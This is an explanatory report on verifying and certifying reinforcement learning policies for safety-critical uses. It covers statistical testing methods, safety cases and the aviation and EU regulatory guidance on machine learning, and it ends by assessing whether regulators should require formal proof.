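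Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems have used these methods for years. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the altered probabilities over several rounds so that engineers do not have to guess them. It also describes adaptive stress testing, in which a second reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances and learns to produce the most likely failures. According to the review, neither estimation nor stress testing gives guarantees, because they may not cover all possible scenarios.

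They are still very good at finding failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a method that generates failures with a diffusion model both found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random simulation had found none. But a search may find the same failure many times. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover a limited part of the failure space, and proposes an estimator with a proven error bound for a finite number of samples.

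### Estimating a policy's value from past data

A hospital can't let an untrained dosing policy practise on patients, but it may have thousands of records of what doctors did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a new policy would have done. The commonest methods apply importance sampling, with each record weighted by

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\text{probability that the new policy takes the recorded action at step } t}{\text{probability that the doctor took it}}$$

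If the new policy is deterministic, a patient's record counts only if the doctor did what the policy would have done at every step. Suppose the doctor and the policy agree on 80% of decisions, independently at each step. They would then agree on all 20 decisions in only 1.2% of records, so about 115 of 10,000 patients' records would count.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern versions of this method on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and judged all of them unreliable for that purpose. The method can even make a bad policy look excellent. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients, so their records, which include most of the deaths, get weights close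 to zero. Those deaths barely count in the estimate, and the policy gets a high score.

Doctors also act on information missing from the records. If they give a strong drug mainly to patients who look sicker than their test results suggest, the drug will seem to do harm. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) accounts for this by calculating a range for the policy's value, given an assumed limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced decisions. The range is informative when these factors mainly affected a single decision.

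More records of the same kind do not help if nobody ever took the actions that the new policy prefers. Coverage is the overlap between the data and the policy. The right way to measure it remained unclear even in the relatively simple linear case studied in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises engineers to estimate coverage first and, if it is poor, to report a range instead of a single value and hold the policy back until they have more data.

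### CORE-RL

A company may buy a policy that it can run but not inspect. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for such policies. A run counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't pass by stopping early to stay safe. The tester runs 10,000 independent episodes and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence, using an exact formula for yes-or-no trials. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5%.

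The tests covered 12 policies, from four algorithms on three simulated robots, and two passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its safety penalty during training. The policy for the ant-like robot failed in 0.81% of runs, with an upper limit of 1.04%, and the policy for the point-shaped robot failed in 2.87%, with an upper limit of 3.28%. Plain TRPO completed the ant's task in more than 98% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of them.

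The third TRPO-Lagrangian policy, for a car, narrowly missed passing, with failures in 4.60% of runs and a limit of 5.10%. It would have passed if the researchers had tested it only under ideal conditions. But they also tested it under eight combinations of noise, so they had to use a stricter limit for each test to keep the overall chance of any wrong result below 10%.

Whether a policy passes depends heavily on the cost budget. The point robot's policy was trained with a cost limit of 25, but the tester allowed 100. With a budget of 25, the average upper limit across nine nearly harmless noise settings rises to 47.5%. Random noise of strength 0.05 in the observations raised this policy's failure rate to 38.9%, while twice as much noise in its actions made almost no difference. Under perturbations that GS and colleagues call adversarial, with strengths up to 0.06, it failed in only about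 3% of runs. The worst perturbation of a given size must do at least as much harm as random noise of that size, so the researchers probably measured the two on different scales.

CORE-RL also calculates a lower bound on average reward, but this bound is far less informative. The point robot's average reward was 21.7, and the guaranteed minimum for that average was −278.

A test of 45 episodes with no failures is enough to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is below 5%, whereas a test with 10 failures needs at least 306 episodes. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. But simply stopping at the first favourable result can raise the chance of passing an unacceptable policy above the promised limit of 10%. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 9.9% chance of passing the 45-episode test. If the tester continues to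 77 episodes when it doesn't pass, and allows one failure, its total chance of passing rises to 14.5%.

### DEPLOY-RL

CORE-RL needs thousands of runs to judge one policy precisely. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, try to judge a new policy from far fewer by learning from the records of earlier ones. The operator first writes a contract, which gives the probability of each operating condition (such as sensor noise, delay or drift), the highest acceptable failure probability and a conventional controller to fall back on. The method then works as follows:

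1. It searches for the boundary between conditions that the policy handles and conditions that it doesn't, concentrating on conditions that are likely under the contract. This takes about 152 simulated runs.
2. A neural network uses the results to predict the policy's failure probability.
3. The method compares earlier predictions with the real failure rates of 500 other policies, and uses the errors to calculate a safety margin.
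4. It approves the policy if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves the conventional controller in charge.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other method in the main comparison. It also reached a decision on more policies, 88.6% against 79.8%. With every method adjusted to decide on 85% of policies, the gap in the unsafe share was smaller, at 4.8% against 7.2% for the closest competitor.

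The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. For example, the guarantee holds if 200 of 1,000 submitted policies are approved and half of those 200 are unsafe. A method that approves every policy also satisfies it if fewer than 10% of the submitted policies are unsafe. An operator who wants to know about the approved policies has to rely on the measured 4.4%.

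### Why the tested conditions matter

Both methods measure how often a policy fails under a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the cart fails in 1% of runs when it is empty and in 50% when it carries a load. If 2% of the test runs include a load, the overall failure rate is about 2%, and the cart meets a 5% limit. At a site where 30% of runs include a load, it fails in nearly 16% of all runs. A proof that covers all loads up to some weight doesn't depend on how common each load is, although it requires the equations of motion.

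Jang and colleagues measured how the share of unsafe policies among those approved changed when real conditions differed from the contract. The share rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions differed by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating with recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

DEPLOY-RL's guarantee also requires the new policy to resemble the 500 used for calibration, which came from repeated training with 18 combinations of settings. If a supplier trains a hundred policies and submits the one with the best simulated score, the policy does not meet this requirement. CORE-RL avoids this problem because it tests the submitted policy itself with fresh runs.

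### Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions

Since no test covers everything, engineers can check during operation whether conditions still resemble the tested ones. The cart that always trained from rest at 4 m never went faster than 2 m/s, so a monitor could raise an alarm above that speed. But checking each quantity separately misses unfamiliar combinations. In training, the cart passed through 3.9 m and reached 2 m/s, but it never moved that fast so close to its starting point. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which concerns Bluebird's simulator, suggests enclosing clusters of past data in simple shapes and treating anything outside them as unfamiliar. This method would flag a cart moving at 2 m/s at 3.9 m.

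Frequent checks cause frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings will stop the cart every 100 seconds on average, and operators will soon switch the monitor off.

Another possible signal is the policy's estimate of future reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about a Bluebird agent, proposes watching for sudden drops in this estimate but warns that a low value does not mean the agent will fail. High values can also mislead, since KataGo predicted a 99% chance of winning in games it went on to lose.

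An alarm also needs a safe response. The cart can brake, but an air traffic agent would have to hand over to a human controller. According to the teaching case, people who mostly watch automation gradually lose track of the situation, which makes them slower to take over.

### Explaining decisions

An explanation can help the controller judge a recommendation. In the teaching case's example, the agent turns one aircraft left because a second is closing from the right, and would not have done so if the second had been five nautical miles further away. Engineers can use similar methods to find out whether a policy relies on sensible inputs or on accidental patterns in its training data.

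A correct explanation can still describe a bad decision. For example, a cart may start to brake because the wall is 1 m away, which is an understandable reason, but at 2.2 m/s it will still crash. According to the teaching case, a reward with the wrong priorities makes an agent consistently wrong in ways that explanations alone are unlikely to reveal. Explanations are most useful for finding faults that engineers can then test for, but they do not establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

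### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Keane and colleagues describe the usual parts. A goal claim sits at the top, with a description of the context in which it is supposed to hold. Below it are more specific claims, the evidence for each, and any assumptions that the argument relies on. For the cart with its shield, the goal claim might be that it never hits the wall in a particular warehouse, supported by four claims:

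- In the model, the cart never hits the wall if the motor has at least 80% of its rated strength and each position reading is within 10 cm of the truth. The evidence is a proof.
- The motor is strong enough. The evidence is a brake test on every trip.
- The sensor is accurate enough. The evidence is a set of 3,000 independent readings, all within 10 cm.
- The cart always starts from rest, and runs the software that the engineers verified. The evidence is an interlock and the build records.

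This layout makes the weakest claim, the one about the sensor, easy to find. By the rule of three, 3,000 good readings show only that the rate of bad ones is below about 0.1%. The cart takes ten readings a second, so it could get a bad one about every 100 seconds. The proof is sound, but it can't replace the missing evidence about the sensor. The engineers need either a much longer sensor test or a shield that tolerates occasional bad readings.

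### AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for machine-learning safety cases, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle is required to succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

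| Stage | What the team produces | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | safety requirements for the learned component | a hazard analysis and the three requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | the requirements in a form that developers can use | no change, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | separate plans for training, internal tests and verification | random layouts, plus starts near the obstacle for verification |
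| 4. Model learning | a policy and a record of how the team built it | a DDPG policy that passes 1,000 internal tests |
| 5. Model verification | results from an independent team | random tests, targeted tests and model checking |
| 6. Deployment | tests of the whole system and a log of errors | only sketched, because the policy fails stage 5 |

Verification results enter the safety case in stage 5, but a separate team plans the checks in stage 3 and keeps them from the developers, who therefore can't train the policy to pass them. The results were:

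| | 500 random runs | 250 runs starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, so the team should return to stage 3. A targeted test found this problem, which random tests and model checking missed.

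Even the favourable results do not establish this conclusion. The measured success rate was 60.8% over 500 runs, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56.5% to 65%, so it may fall below the required 60%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team checked only averages. If half the missions spent 31 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.5 steps, but half the missions would break the limit.

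Model checking doesn't settle these questions. The team estimated its model's transition probabilities from 5,000 simulated runs and reduced each state to a few quantities, such as remaining energy and distance to the obstacle. The calculation is exact for that model, but the model contains sampling error, so a policy that succeeds slightly less than 60% of the time could easily have produced the 60.4% result. The published formulas also swap two labels, so they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense only with the labels corrected, but a model checker would not have detected it.

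AMLAS takes the requirements as given from the wider safety process, and no result from stage 5 can show that they are right. Stage 5 results also cannot show that the simulator matches a real vehicle. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### Project Bluebird

Bluebird's researchers have published an assurance case for their simulator, not for an agent. Its goal claim is that the simulator is accurate and realistic enough to train and test agents. Four strands of argument, each dependent on the one before, cover the data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths and the connection to the agents. Keane and colleagues state that they have not yet shown the claim to be true. For example, they measured a distance of about 32 seconds between the simulated and real distributions of descent times for Boeing 737-800s, but they have not set a threshold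 for an acceptable distance.

The teaching case concerns an agent, but it describes a hypothetical live trial, and the case's goal is to show that the agent's behaviour is explainable, not that it is safe. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,300 parameters. Verifiers already handle larger networks, so proofs about single decisions look feasible. A proof that aircraft stay apart would also need a model of pilots, weather and the rest of the traffic.

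One of the simulator's safety measures resembles the idea behind the cart's shield. It checks, with generous allowances for uncertainty, whether aircraft would stay separated if the agent gave no further instructions.

### When to insist on a proof

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical uses such as civil air transport need rigorous mathematical validation, and that proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. The main argument for this view is that no feasible test can establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can show that formal verification is better at that level either. The choice of method therefore has to rest on reasoning about how systems fail.

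GS and colleagues take the opposite view for policies that arrive as sealed programs, where they consider a proof that no errors exist computationally intractable and a measured failure rate more practical. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers should measure the reliability of ordinary software where they can, because merely following a standard may lead them to miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cautions that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

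The choice between testing and verification should depend on the acceptable failure rate. If a warehouse can tolerate one harmless bump in a thousand runs, 3,000 runs on the real track without a bump are better evidence than a proof, because they also test the motor, the sensor and the floor. If a failure could kill people, tests of a large policy will never be enough, and the engineers should add a verified shield, which works even if they cannot inspect the policy's internals.

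Engineers can multiply the failure rates of the policy and the shield only if the two fail independently. If tests show that the policy makes a dangerous mistake in at most one run in a thousand, and that the shield's assumptions fail in at most one run in a thousand, multiplying gives at most one crash in a million runs. But a faulty position sensor can cause both failures in the same run, just as separately written programs can share a bug. Unless the engineers can show independence, their evidence supports only a claim of at most one crash in a thousand runs.

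## What regulators and technical standards ask for

Before a learned policy may help fly an airliner or dose a patient, its developers have to satisfy a regulator. Aviation regulators have gone into the most detail about what the evidence should look like. As of September 2026, neither the European nor the American aviation regulator had final rules for machine learning. Neither required a mathematical proof about a network, though one part of the European guidance comes close to requiring one.

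### EASA's 2024 guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper isn't binding, but companies can use it to prepare applications, and EASA can refer to it in certification projects.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who takes every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2.

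Aviation engineers also give each component a development assurance level based on the harm its failure could do. Level A is for components whose failure could cause a crash, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C and D, because operational experience is limited and some methods for showing compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet.

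This cap affects the choice between testing and proof because it limits learned components mostly to functions whose failure rates engineers can still measure by testing. Under European rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, which no feasible test can establish. A major failure should occur at most about once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, engineers can support that figure with 300,000 hours without a failure, which a thousand copies of the system could complete in less than two weeks.

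A shield does little to get round the cap. Aviation rules sometimes let engineers develop a component to a lower level if an independent monitor guards it. Issue 02 forbids such reductions within an "AI/ML constituent", which consists of the network and the ordinary software that processes its inputs and outputs. A shield inside the constituent therefore doesn't allow engineers to develop the network to a lower level, even if they have proved the shield correct.

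For the network itself, EASA replaces line-by-line checks of the code with what it calls learning assurance. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate (its operational design domain), shows that the data represent these conditions, trains the network, and verifies it after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify tools or processes for learning assurance, so how to meet the objectives remains open.

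### What EASA means by stability and robustness

Issue 02 requires applicants to verify the stability of the trained model throughout its operational design domain. EASA defines this stability with a formula:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by less than $\delta$, the network's outputs must differ by less than $\varepsilon$. This requirement concerns the robustness of a single decision to small input errors, not whether a system settles at a target.

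An unstable policy can even satisfy this formula while a stable one fails it. The gentle policy for the cart, $a = -(p-2) - 2v$, settles the cart at 2 m. The policy without a brake, $a = -(p-2)$, makes the cart swing further and further from the target. Let $\delta$ be 0.05, with position in metres and speed in metres per second, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 m/s². The output of the policy without a brake changes by less than 0.05, so it passes. The gentle policy also reacts to speed, so its output can change by up to $0.05\sqrt5 \approx 0.11$, and it fails. A developer who tuned a controller to satisfy this formula could remove the part that makes the aircraft settle.

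Older airworthiness rules require aeroplanes to be stable in the control engineer's sense. A flight controller that satisfies EASA's formula would still have to meet those rules, and satisfying the formula doesn't help show that it does. The formula also lets the applicant choose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and any network with bounded outputs passes if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. Applicants have to test the trained network on edge cases, inputs outside its training distribution and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective, but adds that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs.

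That judgement was fair for camera images in 2024 and mostly still is, but it is out of date for small controllers. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proved convergence over whole regions of a quadrotor's state space.

EASA's suggested use of formal methods is also modest. An optimiser could search for inputs that make the network fail, and developers could add them to the training data. KataGo's defences show the limit of this approach, since they worked against known attacks but not new ones.

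### A check that may need formal methods

EASA comes closest to requiring formal methods when a trained network is converted for use on an aircraft. The applicant must list the properties that the conversion should preserve and verify that it has preserved them. EASA writes that specific methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary" for this. However, in its general description of the same step, it also allows applicants to rerun the original test data and compare the results.

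The proof EASA has in mind here compares two versions of a network, so it can be correct even if both versions steer an aircraft into a collision. It is still useful because it lets engineers carry earlier evidence over to the deployed network. How useful it is depends on how much the two versions are allowed to differ. If the tolerance were too wide, the rounded version of the gentle policy would pass, even though it leaves the cart standing outside its band.

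EASA also lists the Winograd method among the optimisations that engineers may make at this stage, provided they confirm that it doesn't change the network's behaviour beyond the expected tolerances. They need to check this carefully, because many of Jia and Rinard's successful attacks on verified classifiers relied on the method's rounding errors.

### Why reinforcement learning needs its own guidance

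Issue 02 mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and adds some objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses data without answers. EASA left reinforcement learning for the next issue. Much of Issue 02 relies on fixed datasets, so it doesn't transfer easily to reinforcement learning.

For example, applicants have to give a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network may do in operation than on its test data. For $n$ independent test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

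$$|\text{test error rate} - \text{true error rate}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is informative for a network that labels separate images. But a cart makes ten decisions a second, so an error rate 1.4 points higher would mean an extra bad decision about every seven seconds, and the bound doesn't show whether the cart recovers from it.

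The inequality also assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. This assumption fails when engineers retrain a policy and it starts to visit other states. Engineers can test whole runs instead, but this requires a simulator or a real machine.

Guidance for reinforcement learning therefore has to cover the simulator and the reward, which take the place of the labelled examples. Someone has to show that the simulator resembles the real environment and explain how the reward relates to the safety requirements.

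### The rulemaking proposal and Issue 03

The first formal proposal for European rules, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The rulemaking's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so Issue 02's unusual definition of stability may well influence the binding rules.

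In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers must train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. This rules out a policy that continues exploring in flight, but not one that finished its training in a simulator. Because the weights stay fixed between updates, any proof about the network also remains valid during that time.

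*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, would extend the agency's non-binding guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 automation (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026), and its consultation page still lists the document as a proposal.

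The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the opening chapters, where EASA acknowledges that a learning system has too many possible inputs to verify exhaustively. EASA aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds by declaring the conditions in which the system may operate and adding safeguards for the rest. A sound verifier can cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one, as the simplest interval bounds do for the cart. But EASA's position is realistic for large networks and for environments that nobody can model well.

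The blog describes two EASA proposals that matter for learned policies. The first would allow an independent "operational oversight system" to monitor Level 3 systems in place of a human. This resembles run-time assurance and would give engineers a smaller component to verify. The second would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A special EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This could favor a useful policy that makes fewer mistakes than the people it assists, but measuring the benefit requires the same kind of operational data that Issue 02 found lacking.

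### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare this "applications-first" strategy with EASA's "standards-first" one. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all save money if the two regulators agreed.

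The FAA uses existing rules wherever it can. If a system raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance and record it in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. It has assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

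Collins first described the network, the conditions it was designed for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing requirements. As in Europe, the network had to meet the full requirements of its assurance level.

This is a helpful precedent for networks that reproduce a known algorithm, as the ACAS Xu networks do. Engineers can compare each output with the algorithm's. A policy learned by trial and error usually has no such reference, so the precedent covers less of what its developers would have to show.

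The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Initially, it will approve only learned AI. A reinforcement learning policy that is frozen after training counts as learned, so its developers could in principle apply for approval without waiting for special guidance.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects requirements based on six characteristics of the deployed model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the design conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of its data. Verifiers can already bound sensitivity for many small networks. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so engineers will normally establish them by testing. None of the six concerns whether a closed loop settles, or whether it stays out of unsafe states over a whole flight. Those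 questions belong to the aircraft's existing safety assessment.

Ordinary software standards are not enough for neural networks. One of their main checks is coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage without showing that the network works well.

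### ED-324 and ARP6983

Aircraft cross borders, so manufacturers don't want to certify the same network twice under different rules. For conventional software, both regulators accept one jointly written standard. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE, an American engineering society, are writing an equivalent for machine learning, which will be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983.

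Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but in slides from June, ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the date as the end of the year. The first version covers only assurance levels C and D because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

The planned process runs from requirements through data management, model design and verification to implementation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe training, validation and test datasets, but no process for designing a reward or checking a training simulator. A team with a learned policy could use the parts on requirements, verification and implementation but would have to work out the rest with its regulator.

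The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. This criticism seems right for safety, because a team can document every training run and still produce a policy that crashes. A proof applies to the finished network however it was trained, which is one reason formal evidence would suit the FAA's approach.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

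Outside aviation, the main European law is the AI Act of 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup plans and redundant components can help provide this resilience, so a shield with a fallback controller fits the law well.

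Under the Act as adopted, Article 15 covers AI safety components in electricity supply, so it could apply to a policy that reroutes power on a grid. It also covers medical devices that need outside assessment, which would include most AI-controlled insulin pumps. It applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires aviation regulators to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in their own rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

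Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, but it is narrower than a control engineer might expect from the term. It applies to systems that continue to learn after they are placed on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. For example, a program might send inspectors mainly to districts where they found violations before. They then find more violations there because they look there more often, and the program learns to send even more inspectors.

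A policy that no longer learns still runs in a closed loop, and sensor errors can drive the springy cart out of its band even though its policy is frozen. The rule on feedback loops doesn't cover this failure, so a regulator would have to address it under the general duty of robustness.

The article sets no numerical limits. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and most of the technical detail will come from harmonised standards. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for these standards.

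Under the original timetable, the requirements would apply to AI in areas such as power grids from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late.

The Act addresses safety mainly through Article 9, on risk management. Providers must reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. They may offer proof as additional evidence, but the Act does not require it.

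### The ISO standard on formal methods

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It describes four kinds of property:

- Stability: the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a set, for example when a classifier gives the same label for every slightly altered version of an image.
- Sensitivity: the output changes by no more than a stated amount.
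- Relevance: the output depends on the inputs that ought to matter.
- Reachability: a network acting in an environment over several steps reaches, or avoids, certain states.

Reachability is the most useful of these for reinforcement learning because it concerns the closed loop. If engineers have a model of a cart, they can use reachability to specify that the cart never reaches the wall. "Stability" again refers to a network's output, not to whether a system settles at a target.

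The standard is a voluntary guide to method. It can help an engineer check whether a policy tolerates a 5 cm sensor error, but the engineer still has to decide whether 5 cm is the right figure. A regulator that wanted formal evidence could refer to the standard for the method but would have to set the properties and limits separately.

Put side by side, the texts fit the three properties unevenly:

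| Text | Robustness | Stability around a target | Safety | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | required, with no fixed limits | not what its "stability" means | left mainly to the aircraft's safety assessment | suggested, and expected for some checks after conversion |
| FAA's six characteristics | partly covered by sensitivity | not among them | left to existing rules | not required |
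| AI Act | required, with no fixed limits | not named | acceptable remaining risk, checked by testing | not required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | defined precisely enough to prove | not what its "stability" means | can be stated as reachability | the subject of the standard, which is voluntary |

### Whether regulators should require proof

The main reason to require proof is that tests cannot cover enough cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. It cites the verification of ACAS Xu as an alternative.

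ACAS Xu also shows how a badly written requirement could fail. The proofs about single decisions would have satisfied a rule that required only "formal evidence", even though Bak and Tran later found collisions. A useful rule would have to state the property to be proved, in this case that the aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter, and the conditions under which it must hold.

Verifiers have become much faster, so computing time is now a weaker objection to requiring verification, but mainly for small networks with a few inputs. A requirement to verify a whole vision system would currently amount to a ban, and it could keep out systems that make flying safer. It might also push developers towards environments that are easy to model, and even then the model can leave something out, as it did when Ivanov and colleagues' verified racing cars crashed.

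Regulators would also have to decide which verification tools to trust, since many of those in the 2026 competition gave incorrect answers. EASA has suggested that an AI-based tool may not need official qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. The same principle would suit verifiers, which would need no qualification if a separate program checked their proofs.

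Proof would not answer every objection to learned systems. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses because people can't follow how they reach decisions. A verifier can show that a network never gives a certain command, but not why it gives the commands it does. The association also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, a demand that no evidence about a network's behaviour could satisfy.

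A general duty to prove properties of neural networks would therefore be a mistake. A narrower duty makes sense for functions at assurance levels A and B, where testing cannot establish the required failure rates. The regulator would name the unsafe states, and the applicant would have to prove that the system avoids them in a stated model. The applicant would also have to give separate evidence that the model fits the aircraft. A verified shield could meet this duty even if the policy were left unverified. Where no such shield is possible, as may happen in crowded airspace with no simple safe fallback, the duty would keep learned policies out of the most critical functions, as EASA's cap already does.

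Regulators probably have some time to work this out. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or human-supervised Level 3 systems, before 2035, and expects the first approvals of unsupervised ones around 2050. AI is improving quickly, so developers may seek approval much earlier.
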